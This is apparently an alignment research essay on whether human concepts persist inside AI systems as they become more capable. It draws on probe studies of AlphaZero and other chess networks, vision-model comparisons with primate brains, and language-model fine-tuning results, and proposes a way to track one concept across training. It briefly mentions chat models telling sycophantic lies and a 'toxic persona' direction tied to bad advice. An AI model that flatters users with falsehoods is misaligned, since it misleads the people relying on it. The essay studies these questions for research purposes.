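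### Human concepts in a chess program

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes a world without natural abstractions as one where AIs' ontologies become more alien as the AIs become more powerful. Chess is a good place to look for this because the best programs are much stronger than any person. DeepMind's AlphaZero is especially useful because it learned only by playing against itself, so any human concepts in it can't have come from human games, although people did invent the rules.

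McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tracked human chess concepts in AlphaZero through a million steps of training. They took some concepts from the scoring rules of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more, such as pins and forks. For each concept, they used positions from human games to train and test probes at all 20 layers of the network's main body and at many points in training. For concepts with a numerical value, they measured accuracy by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

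Probes of AlphaZero for Stockfish's overall assessment of a position did very badly early in training. They began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps, and by 64,000 steps $r^2$ was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onward, where it stayed for the rest of training. A second training run gave similar results. AlphaZero therefore kept something close to Stockfish's standard of a good position as it became superhuman.

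The largest errors in the match had a pattern. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish can ignore this when it scores a position, because its search looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some of these captures itself, which is apparently why the probe found a useful correlate of Stockfish's score rather than the score itself.

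Some concepts also became harder to find in later layers. In the trained network, $r^2$ for threats and for the balance of material peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Early in training, material was mainly what predicted AlphaZero's evaluations, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A network can therefore keep a human concept but give it less weight.

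The main limitation for retargeting is that McGrath and colleagues trained new probes at every checkpoint. Their results show that the information was there each time, but not that it stayed in the same place. Developers who set a goal at step 64,000 and continued training would need to know whether the probe from that step still worked at step 1,000,000.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues are more pessimistic. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they studied a 270-million-parameter chess network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes detected six human concepts with up to about 85% accuracy in the early layers, but usually only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network's thinking becomes less human as it becomes more capable. But they compared layers of one trained network, not weaker and stronger networks. Accuracy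 may fall because the last layers have to choose a move and no longer need concepts that earlier layers have already used.

Their other, more relevant experiment used Chess960, in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order but concepts like a knight outpost (a square where a knight is hard to dislodge) still apply. Probes trained on ordinary chess recognised knight outposts in 84% of ordinary test positions but only 72% of Chess960 positions. The network plays Chess960 at close to amateur level, so it may represent those positions badly. Either way, a match can get worse when the cases change, even if the model hasn't learned anything new.

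### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero also seems to have concepts that people lacked. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for them by finding directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. A direction was kept only if it was teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the network improved on new positions after training on examples of the concept. It also had to be novel, meaning that AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than human games did.

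Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to more such puzzles, and tried a new set. All four did better on the new set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

This is evidence that a superhuman system can have new concepts that experts can at least partly learn. But the study included only four grandmasters, and some of their gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The grandmasters may also have learned to imitate AlphaZero's style without acquiring the concept behind it. The method can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn, because the researchers had first discarded the directions that even another network couldn't learn.

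### Do better vision models see more like people?

Vision research covers hundreds of networks, but whether the match survives depends on what researchers compare. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) looks at how well networks predict the activity of neurons in a part of the monkey brain that recognises objects. Predictions improved as networks became more accurate, up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and then got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, matched the neurons only as well as a small network from 2019.

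Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a photograph that help identify the object, then compared these with the parts that most influenced each network. The best network captured about half the variation in people's choices, and networks more accurate than this one matched people less closely. Some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. Training networks to use the same parts as people made them more human-like again and improved their match with the neurons. The divergence therefore seems to come from how developers train these networks, and they could reduce it.

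The networks in that comparison differed in many ways besides accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks themselves to get a more controlled comparison. If $C$ is the computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations, the scores for matching the brain and for matching behaviour were roughly

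$$S_{\text{brain}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16},\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}.$$

The first score levels off at 0.48 however large $C$ gets. The second, which measures whether networks and primates confuse the same objects, approaches a perfect 1, but halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computation. So with more training, a network's mistakes keep getting more like ours after its internal activity has stopped doing so.

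More recent results are also mixed. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) finds that larger vision transformers, and those that saw each image more often in training, match human perception less well. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compares 25 image generators with people's judgments of how natural images look, and finds that larger generators tend to agree with people more. But larger generators didn't agree with people more about reflections on surfaces, even though people's ratings of these were very consistent. Among networks that analyse images rather than generate them, larger ones didn't reliably agree with people more either.

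Much of this research is about perception, which may matter less for retargeting than how a network sorts things into categories. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that people understand a vision model's features more easily if the model groups things into broadly the same categories as they do. It found no significant relationship between how easily people understand the features and whether the model looks at the same parts of an image as they do. A network could therefore look at a photograph in an unfamiliar way and still have concepts that people recognise. But a network that identifies diamonds partly by the velvet box has still learned a correlate, and Linsley and colleagues' results suggest that higher accuracy won't necessarily correct this.

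These vision studies show no single trend. None of them follows one concept through one model's training, and a developer with a fixed target would need a study that does.

### Before and after further training

Some experiments on language models compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. Wang and colleagues could use the same "toxic persona" direction to control GPT-4o's behaviour before and after training on bad advice, so the direction evidently kept much of its meaning. This is encouraging for retargeting, but the training was brief and narrow, and it made the model use the concept more. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a match would survive training that changes the concept itself.

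Ying and colleagues' results are less reassuring, because their probes for other kinds of truth were worse at recognising sycophantic lies in chat models than in base models. A developer who had chosen "truth" as a target in the base model might find that the concept still worked for geography in the chat model but worked less well for sycophantic lies.

### Added or replaced

As scientists learn more, they keep some concepts and replace others. Physicists kept the concept of temperature when they learned about atoms, and could then explain it better. Chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to release, and nothing in modern chemistry corresponds to it exactly. If a model adds new concepts alongside its old ones, a goal defined in terms of an old concept can keep its meaning. If the new concepts replace the old ones, someone has to translate the goal, and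 may face the same choice as in the corridor.

AlphaZero mostly fits the first description. At the end of training it still had a good approximation of Stockfish's assessment, and it had also acquired concepts new to grandmasters. There is good reason to expect the same of language models, because predicting what people write requires a model to represent human concepts even after it has learned better ones.

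But a model can keep a concept and stop using it to decide what to do, just as an adult can understand a child's theory of government without using it. AlphaZero's changing evaluations are a mild example. If the model still searches for plans that satisfy the old concept, this may not matter much at first. But the model will use its newer concepts to form plans that the old one was never used to evaluate. A diamond agent that learns to make lonsdaleite still has its original concept of diamond, but its goal now has to cover a case that its developers didn't consider.

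The evidence for replacement is weaker. The concepts that fade in the later layers of chess networks are often still present in earlier ones, and most of the vision studies compare separate networks rather than one network as it learns. Chess, however, has fixed rules and pieces. AlphaZero could revise its evaluations of positions, but it never had to learn that a basic category, such as the bishop, did not exist. The fact that it kept human concepts is therefore only limited evidence about whether an AI that revises its physics would keep them.

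### Following one concept through successive models

A direct test would measure the same concept repeatedly as a model learns. At each stage, researchers would apply the original probe unchanged, train a new probe on the same examples, and steer the model along the new probe's direction to see whether steering still affects behaviour as expected.

| Original probe | New probe | Steering | Most likely explanation |
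|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The concept has stayed where it was |
| Fails | Works | Works | The concept has moved, and developers need to retarget |
| Works or fails | Works | Fails | The model has the concept but no longer relies on it |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model has replaced the concept or stores it in a more complicated form |

The original probe is useful only while researchers follow the same network. Separately trained networks have unrelated activations, so a direction from one has no meaning in another, and researchers would have to rely on the new probes. They should also repeat the training with different random starting values, as McGrath and colleagues did once, to see how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to capability.

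Chess would be the easiest place to start, because a computer can label any position. *Playing Dumb* (2026) defines 172 chess concepts precisely enough for a computer to label them, and uses them to study how one fixed network represents positions when it imitates players of different strengths. Researchers could use the same list to follow a network through training, and include Chess960 positions to test whether the network's concepts still match the human ones in unfamiliar positions.

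They could then do the same for language models, using concepts ranging from "made of metal" to "what the user intends". If new probes keep working on strange cases as models improve, the concepts are probably surviving, and developers can keep up by retargeting. A steady fall in accuracy for intentions but not for metal would support Yudkowsky's expectation that reflective concepts are the ones that diverge. A fall would be hardest to catch in advance if it appeared only in cases that earlier models couldn't have produced.

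Those cases are also the hardest to score, because people also have to extend their own concepts to cover them. People would have to decide whether lonsdaleite counts as diamond before they could mark a model wrong about it. De Blanc noted that people go through ontological crises too, and suggested studying how they reinterpret their values when this happens.
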